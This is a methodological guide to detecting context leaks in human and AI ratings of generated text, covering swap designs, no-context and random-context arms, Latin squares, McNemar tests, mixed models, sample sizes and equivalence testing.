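The reply "Yes, you can mix them" is harmless if the question was about two tins of paint, but it could put someone in hospital if the question was about bleach and an acidic cleaner. Raters who flag the reply only in the second case have understood the criterion.

Researchers sometimes treat harm as a property of the text alone. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) sorted the criteria from 3,334 papers on text generation into an extended version of the QCET taxonomy, and placed the absence of toxic or harmful content among the qualities of an output in its own right. This suits threats and insults better than advice. A language model did the sorting from the names of the criteria alone, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation. The name "harmful" can stand for different questions. In Hosking and colleagues' audit, the question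 was whether the response was "unsafe, harmful or likely to cause offence in some way". The answer would be yes for both an insult and a dangerous instruction, although only the insult would be equally bad under most other prompts.

Politeness has a similar split. The QCET taxonomy treats formality as a feature of the text and appropriateness as relative to a situation or an audience. In one of its examples of appropriateness, parents of premature babies rated how well medical reports written for them took their emotional state into account. The hardware chain's assistant might write "Great choice, enjoy your new ladder!" to a customer who has just bought one. The same reply to a customer who has written to say that the ladder collapsed would be equally formal but much less polite.

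### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

Whether a swap preserves the correct rating depends on the criterion, so keeping the swap small doesn't avoid these problems. Replacing a customer's question with an entire newspaper article doesn't change the correct rating for the answer's spelling. But a safe answer may become dangerous when a single word changes, as when "Can I mix these two paints?" becomes "Can I mix these two cleaners?"

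The rule also covers edits to the target. *Hey, guess what* (2026) includes a yes-or-no question about whether a statement can stand alone, with pairs of examples. "Mary crashes into a car" can stand alone, but "Mary crashes into another car" can't, because "another" implies a car already mentioned. Both sentences are grammatical, so the edit changes the correct answer about standing alone but not the one about grammaticality. The designer therefore needs a separate prediction for every combination of swap and criterion.

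### Making a disputed prediction definite

The easiest remedy is to reword the criterion so that it no longer depends on the context. The QCET taxonomy has templates for this, such as "looking at its form only and ignoring its content/meaning", and one definition of grammaticality in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) ends with "regardless of its content and meaning". The hardware chain could replace "Does the answer wrongly refuse?" with "Does the answer decline to help?", and its question about format with "Does the answer contain a numbered list?" However, rewording changes what the question tests. A team that worries about wrongful refusals would learn whether its raters recognise refusals consistently, but not whether they can tell wrongful refusals from proper ones.

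For factual accuracy and self-contradiction, it is better to keep the question and choose targets that stand alone. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, give a definition of a successful rewrite that designers can adopt. A sentence s′ is a valid stand-alone version of a sentence s in context c if

1. a reader can interpret s′ with no context at all, and
2. s′ with no context is true under exactly the same conditions as s in context c.

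One example is the sentence "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final", from a page about Croatia at the football World Cup. The stand-alone version replaces "their" with the team's name and adds the name of the competition.

Only about 30% of the sentences sampled from Wikipedia could stand alone as written. Most of the rest needed small edits, and annotators judged that roughly 10% couldn't be fixed that way. Wikipedia is a fairly easy source, since a pilot study found news, fiction and social media harder. A complete chatbot answer may stand alone more often than a single sentence because it often names its subject somewhere, but a team would need to read a sample to check.

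A language model can do much of the rewriting. A prompt in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) tells the model to make the sentence understandable out of context while keeping its meaning and staying as close as possible to the original. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds a useful rule that the model should label a sentence "Cannot be decontextualized" and stop if the context leaves several reasonable readings open. Raters must see the rewritten version in both arms, or the target will differ along with the context. Selecting answers that already stand alone avoids rewriting but favours long, explicit answers, whose leak rate may not hold for short replies.

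Making a sentence stand alone does much less to keep judgments of harm and politeness fixed. Choi and colleagues' definition preserves what a sentence states and deliberately leaves out what it merely implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the reply that its best result was reaching the 2018 final implies that it hasn't. In reply to another question, the same sentence may not imply this. Offence and bad advice often lie in what an answer implies, so a fully explicit sentence can still be tactless or dangerous in one context and fine in another.

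The remaining remedy is to have experts rate each target in both contexts before the ordinary raters see it. If the experts give the same rating twice, the target can serve as a test of invariance. If they give different ratings, the team knows how much change to expect. Suppose that the hardware chain's experts find 2% of answers harmful under their own questions and 5% after the swap, while ordinary raters flag 3% and 10%. The raters' figure rises by 7 percentage points, and the real increase in harm accounts for 3 of them:

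(10% − 3%) − (5% − 2%) = 4 percentage points.

Without the experts, the team would have blamed its raters for all 7.

Hosking and colleagues took a similar precaution in another part of their audit, where they used hidden instructions to make chatbots answer more or less assertively. Because the instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers contained, they annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves. By their count, the less assertive answers had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones. These answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues describe their annotations as a useful estimate, but not strictly unbiased. Experts who see a gin recipe under a news article can form a bad impression of the recipe too. Asking them to quote the words that justify each flag makes such errors easier to catch.

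Experts sometimes can't agree on the correct rating for a target. In *FECT* (2025), a study of AI-generated claims about contact-centre conversations, annotators met several times to discuss which claims were factual. They could agree when the messages implied the evidence, even indirectly, but not on some claims about a customer's feelings, such as frustration that no message implied, or about how two things in the conversation were related. A target like this has no settled correct rating in either context, so a change in its rating can't be counted as a leak or as a correct response. The team should drop such targets before the main ratings begin, because dropping them later would let the team remove the ones that spoil the result.

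## Choosing the swap and the comparison

Once a team has written down its predictions, it has to decide which part of the context to replace and which ratings to compare. Both choices affect what a change in the ratings means.

### What to replace

Replacing each part of the context tests for a different leak.

| What changes | A rating that should stay fixed | Leak that the swap tests for |
|---|---|---|
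| Prompt | Self-contradiction in an answer | Raters find an irrelevant answer less consistent |
| Reference (a model answer or translation for comparison) | Accuracy of a translation, if both references are correct | Raters reward wording that resembles the reference |
| Surrounding text | Grammar of a single sentence | Raters judge the passage, or the sentence's fit with it |
| Information about the source | Spelling in an essay | Raters judge the author's reputation |
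| Earlier scores or opinions | Any quality that the rater can see in the target | Raters follow other people's judgments or react against them |

The gin recipe under a news article is a prompt swap, the kind Hosking and colleagues used. Other kinds of swap need more care because the new context can change the correct rating or give the rater real information.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, swapped the reference translations. They took 100 machine translations from Chinese into English, each with four professional reference translations, and divided 20 volunteers into four groups of five. All groups rated the same machine translations from 1 to 5, but each group compared them with a different reference. The group averages were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. The machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged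 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 when it was "However, you cannot choose yourself."

The lower rating may have been correct rather than a sign that wording affected judgments of meaning. Raters were judging how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, and "You cannot choose yourself" arguably means something different. Fomicheva and Specia also picked the sentences for which similarity to the four references varied most, which makes an effect easier to find but larger than it would be in ordinary work.

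In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) also objected that each volunteer had seen only one set of references, so a difference between groups could be a difference between people. Among volunteers with the same references, individual averages differed by as much as 0.97, more than the 0.76 between the highest and lowest group averages. This comparison is too strict, because an average over five people should vary less than one person's average. A rough calculation from the spreads within the four groups suggests that chance would typically put about 0.3 between the highest and lowest group averages, so 0.76 still needs an explanation. But Ma and colleagues also found errors in the original significance test, and they found no significant evidence of reference bias in their own crowdsourced experiment.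 Whether references bias human raters in this way remains an open question. A team can avoid part of the dispute by having each rater work with references from all the sets.

Information about the source is easy to swap because it can be a single sentence. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a test in which a language model assessed business models. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person called Saeid Kazemi backed the business model. The famous names shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points. All three versions contained a sentence of the same form, so the presence of an extra sentence can't explain the difference. However, an experienced investor's support might be weak evidence that a business is sound. A prediction of no change is easier to defend when raters can check the quality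 in the text itself.

Other people's opinions raise the same problem. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six AI judges rate identical answers with and without the views of six named people who had discussed the question. The views moved different judges' ratings in opposite directions, so an average over all the judges could hide the effect. But some of the views were correct, and a judge that changed its rating after reading correct views may simply have been better informed. In a separate check, the judges gave known-correct answers a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 73.3% of cases without the right answer in front of them, and in 97.5% of cases with it.

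### The three arms

Moving an answer from its own prompt to another answer's prompt removes a context that fits and adds one that clashes. Comparing ratings between these two arms therefore mixes the two effects. A third arm, in which raters see the answer with no context, can help separate them, but those raters also have less to read, which can affect their ratings too.

A simple model shows what each comparison measures. Let q be the average rating of the targets on their own, r the effect of having to read any context, f the effect of a context that fits and c the effect of one that clashes. Then

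own = q + r + f,
none = q,
swapped = q + r + c.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| swapped − own | c − f, the clash and the loss of fit together |
| own − none | r + f, reading and fit together |
| swapped − none | r + c, reading and clash together |

The reading effect cancels out of swapped − own if both contexts take the same effort to read. Swapped − own is the difference between the other two comparisons, so the three arms give only two independent numbers for three unknowns. To find r, f and c separately, the researcher has to assume that one of them is zero or add a neutral context, such as a passage of the same length that neither fits nor clashes.

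In the invented example with 200 chatbot answers, raters flagged 3% as self-contradictory under their own prompts and 11% under swapped ones. Suppose the team adds a no-context arm, and that reading a short prompt has little effect in itself. If raters flag 4% of the answers when they see them alone, most of the 8-point leak comes from the clash between the answers and the swapped prompts. If they flag 10%, the wrong prompt hardly matters, and most of the leak comes from the right prompt lowering the flag rate. The right prompt may make raters lenient, or it may help them see that two statements are about different things. In the second case, raters needed the prompts to judge the answers correctly, and the team should have excluded those answers.

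Raters in the no-context arm can't judge whether an answer is relevant to a prompt they haven't seen, so the team has to drop the relevance question from the form and loses its attention check.

*Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (Lee, 2026) shows how much a neutral arm can add. Lee asked AI models to price a necklace that had cost $2.43. One photograph showed it on a person in a tailored blazer against a wood-panelled wall, another showed it on the same person in casual clothes in a recycling yard, and another, the neutral arm, showed it by itself. Neither setting is the necklace's "own" context, but the ratios are calculated the same way. The table gives ratios of average prices.

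| Model | Blazer ÷ yard | Blazer ÷ necklace alone | Yard ÷ necklace alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.32 | 3.30 | 0.99 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.57 | 2.28 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.47 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.23 | 1.87 | 1.52 |

The photograph of the necklace alone is needed as a baseline. Compared with it, the yard made no difference to Claude's price and lowered Kimi's by about a third. Without it, the two models would look alike, since both gave a price more than three times as high with the blazer as in the yard. Either photograph of a person raised Grok's price by at least half, but comparing only those two would miss this effect, because the ratio between them was 1.23 and could easily be due to chance. Lee used only one necklace and about ten sessions for each model and photograph, so the exact ratios may not hold for other objects.

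### Sentences with and without their context

Bernardy, Lappin and Lau (2018), in *The Influence of Context on Sentence Acceptability Judgements*, studied how context affects ratings of *acceptability*, which is how natural a sentence seems to a native speaker. They ran 100 Wikipedia sentences through machine translation into each of four other languages and back, which introduced errors and gave them 500 sentences of varying quality. They then compared two arms, own context and no context, by collecting 20 ratings of each sentence in its original passage and 20 of the sentence alone, on a scale from 1 to 4.

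On average, context raised the ratings of sentences that scored below 3.28 and slightly lowered those of sentences that scored above it. For example, "david acker, harry' son, the president of the sleepy' in 2001" averaged 1.47 alone and 2.46 in its passage, while the original English sentence fell from 3.47 to 3.38. This movement towards the middle, called *compression*, made raters agree less because good and bad sentences were harder to tell apart. The correlation between one rater and the average of the others fell from .63 to .29.

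Bizzoni and Lappin (2018), in *The Effect of Context on Metaphor Paraphrase Aptness Judgments*, found the same pattern in a different task. They asked raters to judge how well a literal sentence, such as "The crowd was huge and noisy," paraphrased a metaphor, such as "The crowd was a roaring river." They put 200 pairs into short passages, most of which they wrote themselves, and compared the new ratings with earlier ratings of the pairs alone. In context, 71% of the pairs that had a rounded average of 4 out of 4 dropped to 3, and 68% of those that had averaged 1 rose to 2. Ratings of pairs in the middle mostly stayed the same.

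Two explanations seemed plausible. Under *discourse coherence*, raters look for a sensible reading of the whole passage, so a sentence with errors seems better when the passage makes its meaning clear. Under *cognitive load*, reading the passage uses up attention, so raters make more mistakes. These mistakes would raise the average for the worst sentences, which can't be rated below 1, and lower the average for perfect ones. Neither study could distinguish between the explanations, because a sentence's own passage both fits it and takes attention to read.

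### Adding a random context

Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, added the missing arm. They started with 50 Wikipedia sentences and used the same translation method to produce 250. One group of raters saw only the sentence, another first read the three sentences before it in the article, and a third first read three consecutive sentences from a different article. No one was in more than one arm. Lau and colleagues recruited 20 raters for each set of ten sentences, and after quality checks each sentence averaged 15 to 18 ratings per arm.

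Several details of the procedure are worth copying. In both context arms, raters had to pick the topic of the passage from four options, which showed whether they had read it. The target sentence appeared on the next screen, with the same instructions in every arm. Raters were not asked to judge how well the sentence fitted the passage, so the correct rating for the question as worded was the same in all three arms.

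If coherence causes compression, a random passage from another article should not produce it, because there is little connection to find, whereas if cognitive load causes it, any passage should. Lau and colleagues found compression with both real and random passages. Overall, context raised the ratings of bad sentences (those at 1.5 or below) by 0.45 and lowered those of good sentences (3.5 or above) by 0.08. The amount of compression did not differ significantly between real and random passages (p = .36), which favours the cognitive load explanation.

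Coherence also mattered. When Lau and colleagues compared the two context arms, sentences scored higher after their own passage than after a random one (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁸), by about the same amount at every level of quality. Both groups had read three sentences, so load can't easily explain the difference.

In terms of the simple model, Lau and colleagues treated the random passage as pure reading effort, with c = 0, and attributed the rest to fit. The data don't rule out that an unrelated passage also annoyed or confused raters, in which case part of the apparent benefit of the real passage is a penalty for the wrong one. This makes no difference when testing whether context affects the rating at all, but it matters to a team that wants to fix the problem, because giving raters less to read would reduce the load without reducing the penalty.

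Regression to the mean can also make ratings look compressed. A sentence that happens to get unusually low ratings from one group will tend to get higher ones from the next, even if nothing else changes. In a footnote to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) reports that a regression analysis of Lau and colleagues' data ruled this out. The analysis didn't cover the metaphor ratings, and regression to the mean may account for some of the change in those.

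A team that looks only at averages can miss compression. If 50 poor answers gain 0.3 points in the swapped arm and 50 good ones lose 0.3, the average change is zero even though the context affected every answer. Comparing the arms separately for good and poor targets would show these changes. The team should sort the targets by ratings from other people, because sorting them by the ratings in one arm would create regression to the mean.

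### Pictures as context

In *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*, Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) repeated the three-arm experiment with pictures. They collected 75 sentences from news, books and Wikipedia, made 225 worse versions by machine translation, and generated a matching picture for each original. In each arm, 20 to 25 people rated each batch of sentences. Raters in one arm saw no pictures, those in another saw the matching picture before each sentence, and those in the third saw a different sentence's picture. Raters in the two picture arms first had to identify the main object in the picture.

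| Average rating (1 to 4) | No picture | Matching picture | Another sentence's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 3.54 | 3.54 | 3.53 |
| Badly translated sentences | 1.96 | 2.02 | 1.94 |

The pictures made almost no difference. The worst sentences seemed slightly better after a matching picture, and an irrelevant picture had no detectable effect. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can ignore a picture while judging a sentence but can't ignore text they have just read. This is plausible, but they didn't test pictures and text with the same sentences, so the difference between the studies may have other causes.

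AI models from early 2025 and before reacted differently. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B showed compression after pictures, much as people do after text, while InternVL3-8B showed the opposite. *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, a 2026 study of single-word ratings, found that vision-language models came closer to human ratings of concrete words when they saw a matching photograph, but moved further from human ratings of abstract words. People who rated 500 of the words showed no comparable decline. For the comparison, the researchers used a plain white image rather than no picture, so the task had the same format in both arms. A team can use a similar placeholder in a text task, though an empty box may make raters think something failed to load.

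These results mean that a team can't assume raters who pass with one kind of context will pass with another, or that AI judges will pass where people do. For example, raters who ignore an irrelevant picture may still be affected by an irrelevant paragraph.

### Building the swapped pairs

The simplest way to assign new contexts is to permute the existing ones. Jang and colleagues gave sentence 1 the picture for sentence 2, sentence 2 the picture for sentence 3, and so on, with the last sentence getting the first picture. Every target and every context then appears once in the own arm and once in the swapped arm, so only the pairing differs. If one prompt is unusually long or upsetting, it affects both arms. Drawing contexts at random from a larger collection doesn't guarantee this balance.

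An ordinary shuffle is not enough, because some targets may get their own context back. The probability that a shuffle of many items leaves none in its original place is

1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … ≈ 0.37.

Nearly two in three random shuffles return at least one context to its own target, and on average one context returns. Shuffling the list of items and then moving every context along by one place avoids this. Moving the contexts along by two places instead gives a different set of swaps, so the team can check whether a result depends on a few odd pairs.

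The full procedure has five steps:

1. Remove duplicate and nearly identical prompts. If two customers asked when the Leeds store opens, swapping their questions changes nothing.
2. Divide the items into groups with the same source and similar context length, such as customer questions of up to 30 words.
3. Shuffle each group and move its contexts along by one place. A group with a single item has to join another group.
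4. Read the new pairs, and reshuffle the group if an answer happens to fit its new prompt.
5. Check that each target is identical in all arms.

Groups matter because a permutation balances the arms as a whole but not each target. A short recipe may be paired with a 600-word article instead of its ten-word request, while a news summary gets the request instead of its article. The recipe's raters then have far more to read, and any change in their ratings may come from the extra reading. Lau and colleagues avoided this problem by using three-sentence contexts in both arms. But narrow groups make accidental fits more common, because prompts from the same source resemble each other more.

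For text, a program can compare the stored targets character by character, but someone should also check the screen, because a long prompt might push the end of the answer out of view or the form might format the answer differently. Bernardy and colleagues put the target in bold in the context arm, and a team that does this should use bold in the other arms as well. Pictures and recordings are harder to keep identical, which is why Nisbett and Wilson needed their silent films. Lee's photographs differed in lighting and pose as well as in clothing. Lee also tried written descriptions, but the jewellery differed between them, with hoop earrings in the one for the recycling yard and drop earrings in the formal one.

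### How close the new context should be

A team can choose a context that has nothing to do with the target (a far swap) or one on the same topic (a near swap). With a far swap, the correct relevance rating is obvious, so it works as an attention check. The mismatch is also striking enough to give a bad impression to raters who are prone to one. But raters may realise the item is a test or assume the form is broken.

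Near swaps look more like the mistakes that chatbots make, and raters are less likely to recognise them as tests. But the correct relevance rating may be debatable, and if the answer says "it" without naming what it means, raters are more likely to take the word as referring to something in the new context. Near swaps therefore need more checking by experts.

Evidence from language models suggests that passing a far swap is weak evidence of passing a near one. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) measured whether models assigned a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in a pair. Putting unrelated Wikipedia text before the pair made little difference, however long the text was. Sentences of the same type as the pair had a large effect, with acceptable ones improving the models' choices and unacceptable ones pushing them far below chance.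 *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested AI safety judges and found that completely irrelevant information barely changed most judges' performance. This is reassuring for far contexts, but an overall score can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions.

Suppose the hardware chain's assistant has written this about an invented product: "The Harrow 18V drill comes with one battery and a charger. The battery takes an hour to charge and lasts for about 40 minutes of drilling." The drill's name appears in the answer, so the correct ratings for accuracy and self-contradiction are the same under all four questions.

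| Context | Customer's question | Is the answer relevant? | What extra error flags would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | "What comes with the Harrow 18V drill, and how long does the battery last?" | Yes | (baseline) |
| Unrelated | "Which of your paints is best for a nursery?" | No | An irrelevant answer makes a bad impression |
| Same topic | "How long does the battery in the Harrow lawnmower last?" | No | Raters mistake a statement about the wrong product for a false one |
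| Same product | "Why do you sell the Harrow 18V drill without a battery?" | Yes, because it corrects the customer | Raters believe the customer, or take "contradicts itself" to mean "contradicts the question" |

The question about the missing battery is closest to the original, but it may cause more errors than the question about paint. It tests a specific misunderstanding, which an unrelated question can't do. It doesn't work as an attention check, because the answer is relevant both before and after the swap. The team also has to write the question by hand, so it doesn't come from the permutation and appears in only one arm.

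Far swaps are better for a first check because they are easy to build and also serve as attention checks. If they reveal a leak, near swaps can help find its cause. Even if they don't, the team needs some near swaps before it relies on separate scores for answers that are only slightly off topic.

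## Assigning the items to raters and analysing the ratings

The own and swapped arms contain the same answers, but no rater should see an answer in both. A rater who sees the gin recipe again under a news article may remember ticking "no contradiction" and tick it again to be consistent, which would hide a leak. The rater may also guess what the team is testing. *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm*, which compares methods for eye-tracking experiments on language, similarly warns that when items repeat, participants can notice patterns, for example that a scene always returns in the other condition.

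### The Latin square

The usual solution is a Latin square, a table in which every condition appears once in each row and once in each column. Here is one for three raters and 15 targets in sets of five.

| | Targets 1–5 | Targets 6–10 | Targets 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Own context | No context | Swapped context |
| Rater B | Swapped context | Own context | No context |
| Rater C | No context | Swapped context | Own context |

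Each rater sees every target once, and the three raters together cover every target in every arm. If the team shifts the contexts within each set of five, no rater sees the same prompt twice. A rater who flags nearly everything will raise the rate in all three arms by a similar amount, so differences in raters' severity largely cancel. They don't cancel when each arm has its own raters, as in Lau and colleagues' experiment.

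The method also works with many more conditions. *EMTeC*, a collection of eye movements recorded while people read AI-written texts, used 14 versions of each of 42 texts. The researchers made 14 lists, so that each participant read every text once and every version type three times, in random order. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) used a square with four tasks, one in which people solved reasoning problems and three in which they graded solutions. Half of the participants solved first and half graded first, in case fatigue or practice affected the results. A team with a no-context arm can vary the order in the same way, because the no-context items need a form without the relevance question and may have to come in a separate block.

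### How many swap items to include

In the square above, a third of each rater's items are swapped. That is too many, because raters who often see mismatched prompts may stop paying attention to prompts. The team would then underestimate the leak in its ordinary ratings.

Psychologists have studied a similar effect with the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word and have to name the colour of its ink. They are slower when the word names a different colour. According to *In Support of a Distinction between Voluntary and Stimulus-Driven Control*, a review of this research, this slowdown is greater when most words match their ink than when most don't. One explanation is that people give less weight to the word when it is usually misleading.

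How often each kind of prompt is mismatched may matter as well as the overall share of mismatches. *Strategic attention to memory* describes experiments by Larry Jacoby and colleagues in which half of all words matched their ink colour, but some words usually matched and others usually didn't. The interference depended on how often each word matched. By analogy, if every news article in a batch comes with an unrelated answer, raters may learn to ignore news articles even if there are only a few. The team should spread the swaps over all kinds of prompt.

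Adding swap items also makes irrelevant answers more common, which could change how readily raters call an answer irrelevant. People who search for rare targets, such as cancerous cells in a blood sample, usually become reluctant to report them, but *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that some experiments found the opposite.

None of these studies gives a percentage for swap items. A share of 5% to 10% seems a sensible compromise, and the attention tests in Community Alignment's training phase were within that range. A rater could do the 15 items in the square among 85 ordinary ones that the team needed rated anyway, so that five of the 100 items are swapped.

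### Showing answers singly or in pairs

Many projects show raters two answers to the same prompt. Hosking and colleagues chose two because an earlier study had found better agreement when raters saw several outputs at once, but they thought five long answers would be too tiring. Raters still judged each answer separately, but each mismatched answer appeared next to one that fitted the prompt, so it may have looked worse by contrast. For example, a gin recipe shown under a news article may seem more confused beside a competent summary than it would alone.

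The evidence for such an effect is indirect. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features of an answer influenced AI judges more when they chose between two answers than when they scored answers singly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges' average scores for paired answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. When the judges had to choose between the answers, they often picked a different one when asked again. Both studies concern forced choices by AI judges, whereas Hosking and colleagues' human raters could give both answers the same rating.

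Direct comparison also works less well when most answers have no fault. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), people either rated summaries from 1 to 7 or ranked five summaries of the same article. Those who ranked agreed more about coherence (an agreement coefficient of .43, compared with .22 for ratings) but less about repetition (.18, compared with .27), probably because most summaries contained no repetition and the ranking form didn't allow ties. Self-contradiction is similarly rare, so single ratings are the better choice.

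If the ordinary work uses pairs, the swap items should too, so that the team measures leaks under its normal conditions. The team should compare the mismatched answer with the same answer in its own context, not with its neighbour, because the contrast may also make the neighbour look better. If raters flag 11% of mismatched answers, 3% of the same answers in their own contexts and 1% of the neighbours, the leak is 8 points, but a comparison with the neighbours would give 10. To find out how much of the leak comes from contrast, the team can show some mismatched answers next to another mismatched answer.

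### The 200 answers again

To analyse the 8-point leak in the invented example, we need to know how each answer's two ratings for self-contradiction go together.

| | Flagged in swapped context | Not flagged in swapped context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in own context | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Not flagged in own context | 20 | 174 | 194 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

Give each answer a difference score of +1 if raters flagged it only in the swapped context, −1 if they flagged it only in its own, and 0 otherwise. The average is

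(20 − 4) / 200 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from such differences when two sets of scores cover the same items. It is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of items, here 0.338 / √200 = 0.024. The 95% confidence interval is

0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.024,

or about 3 to 13 percentage points. The data therefore fit a small leak as well as a large one, but not a leak of zero.

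McNemar's test gives a p-value for the same comparison. It uses only the 24 answers whose two ratings differ. If the context had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to have its flag in either arm, like 24 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 20, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.0015.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to choose 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 answers out of 24.

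This is the exact version of the test, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) advise against in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* because it is too cautious. They prefer the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives p = 0.0009 here. Its false-positive rate never exceeded the intended 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they calculated. The choice of version doesn't change the conclusion here, but it can with fewer answers. In one of their examples, the number of children with over-reactive airways rose from 2 to 8 out of 21 after a stem cell transplant. The exact test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p test gives p = 0.039.

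### When a few raters do most of the work

These calculations treat the 200 difference scores as independent, which is reasonable if nearly every rating comes from a different person. But suppose four people gave all the ratings, and the swap raised one person's flag rate by 32 points and didn't affect the other three. The average leak would still be 8 points, but an interval of 3 to 13 points would be misleading about raters in general, because the whole effect comes from one person.

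Steen and Markert measured how serious this problem can be. They used real ratings to estimate how much raters differ in severity and in which summarizer they prefer, then simulated studies of equally good summarizers, with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. When the same three people rated everything, ordinary significance tests gave false positives in about 40% of the studies, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 people, the false-positive rate was still about 3 percentage points too high.

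A *mixed model* takes these differences into account. For yes-or-no ratings, it can have the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + u + v + (β + w) × S,

where p is the probability of a flag and S is 1 in the swapped context and 0 in the answer's own. The baseline is μ, while u is the rater's general readiness to flag and v is how contradictory the target looks. The average leak is β, and w is the amount by which this rater's leak differs from the average. With the 200 answers, if we ignore u, v and w, β is 1.39, which means that the swap multiplied the odds of a flag by 4.

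A team needs such a model, or something equivalent, whenever each rater judges many swap items or each target gets several ratings in an arm. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), for example, used a model with effects for both the rater and the item. It had no term like w, but a leak test should include one. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* warns that leaving such terms out produces too many false positives when people differ in how they respond to the conditions. Including too many such terms makes real effects harder to detect and may prevent the software from finding a solution.

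The Latin square allows a simpler analysis. If each group of three raters works on its own 15 targets, the team can calculate one leak per group and treat the leaks as independent, since no two groups share a rater or a target. With 29 groups, an ordinary t-test on the 29 leaks is enough. Steen and Markert found that this kind of averaging loses no power when there are enough groups, but it only works if the team plans the assignment before collecting ratings.

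### How many targets are needed

To plan a study, the team chooses the smallest leak that it wants to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, with independent targets, the number per arm is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The table applies this formula to a leak that doubles the flag rate.

| Flag rate, own → swapped | Targets per arm | Expected flags, own and swapped |
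|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 200 | 20 and 40 |
| 5% → 10% | 430 | 22 and 43 |
| 2.5% → 5% | 900 | 23 and 45 |
| 1% → 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.3% → 0.6% | 7,800 | 23 and 47 |

The right-hand column is nearly the same in every row. To detect a doubling, a team needs a little over 20 flags in one arm and about 45 in the other, so it has to collect more answers when the error is rarer. Using the same targets in both arms helps somewhat, but not much when few answers get flags in both. In the example with 200 answers, this pairing reduces the variance by only about a tenth.

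A test with 5 swap items per rater would need 87 raters to cover 435 targets. With a fixed budget, it is better to collect one rating per arm on more targets than several ratings on fewer targets, as Steen and Markert found for comparisons of summarizers. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends more raters per item, but as a way to enlarge studies that are too small. It found that a common design in language research, with three raters and 100 items, can reliably detect only large effects, of about a fifth of the rating scale or more.

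Self-contradiction is often too rare for a small test. In Hosking and colleagues' audit, raters reported it in 0.3% to 2.5% of outputs, depending on the system. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a team with 200 answers can expect 2 flags in one arm and 4 in the other, which is almost no evidence of a difference. The exact McNemar test can't give a p-value below 0.05 unless the ratings of at least six answers change. Finding no flags is weak evidence too. By the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* explains, an event that doesn't occur in n cases could still have a true rate as high as 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 answers.

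Teams can get more information from the same number of answers by choosing ones that are hard to judge, because a bad impression is more likely to change the verdict on a doubtful answer than on a clearly consistent one. One way to find hard answers is to have other people rate a larger set first and keep the answers that only some of them flagged. The leak in such a sample will probably be larger than in ordinary work, so teams can use it to check whether the raters are prone to leaks, but not to estimate how far off their published scores are. A scale from 1 to 5 can also help, because a slightly more suspicious rater may lower a score without being ready to tick "contradicts itself".

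### Why a non-significant difference is not a pass

Suppose another team has only 50 answers. Raters flag one of them only in its own context and five only in the swapped context. The estimated leak is again 8 points, but the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.22. If this team reported that it found no leak, it would be passing its raters because the study was small. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the data can't rule out a leak twice as large as the first team's estimate. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call confusing "not significant" with "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

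To pass its raters, a team has to show that any leak is too small to matter. It can do this with an *equivalence test*, in which the null hypothesis is that the leak is large enough to matter. The team chooses a margin, such as 3 percentage points, and uses two one-sided tests to try to reject two hypotheses, that the leak is +3 points or more and that it is −3 points or less. If it can reject both at the 5% level, the raters pass. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely between −3 and +3.

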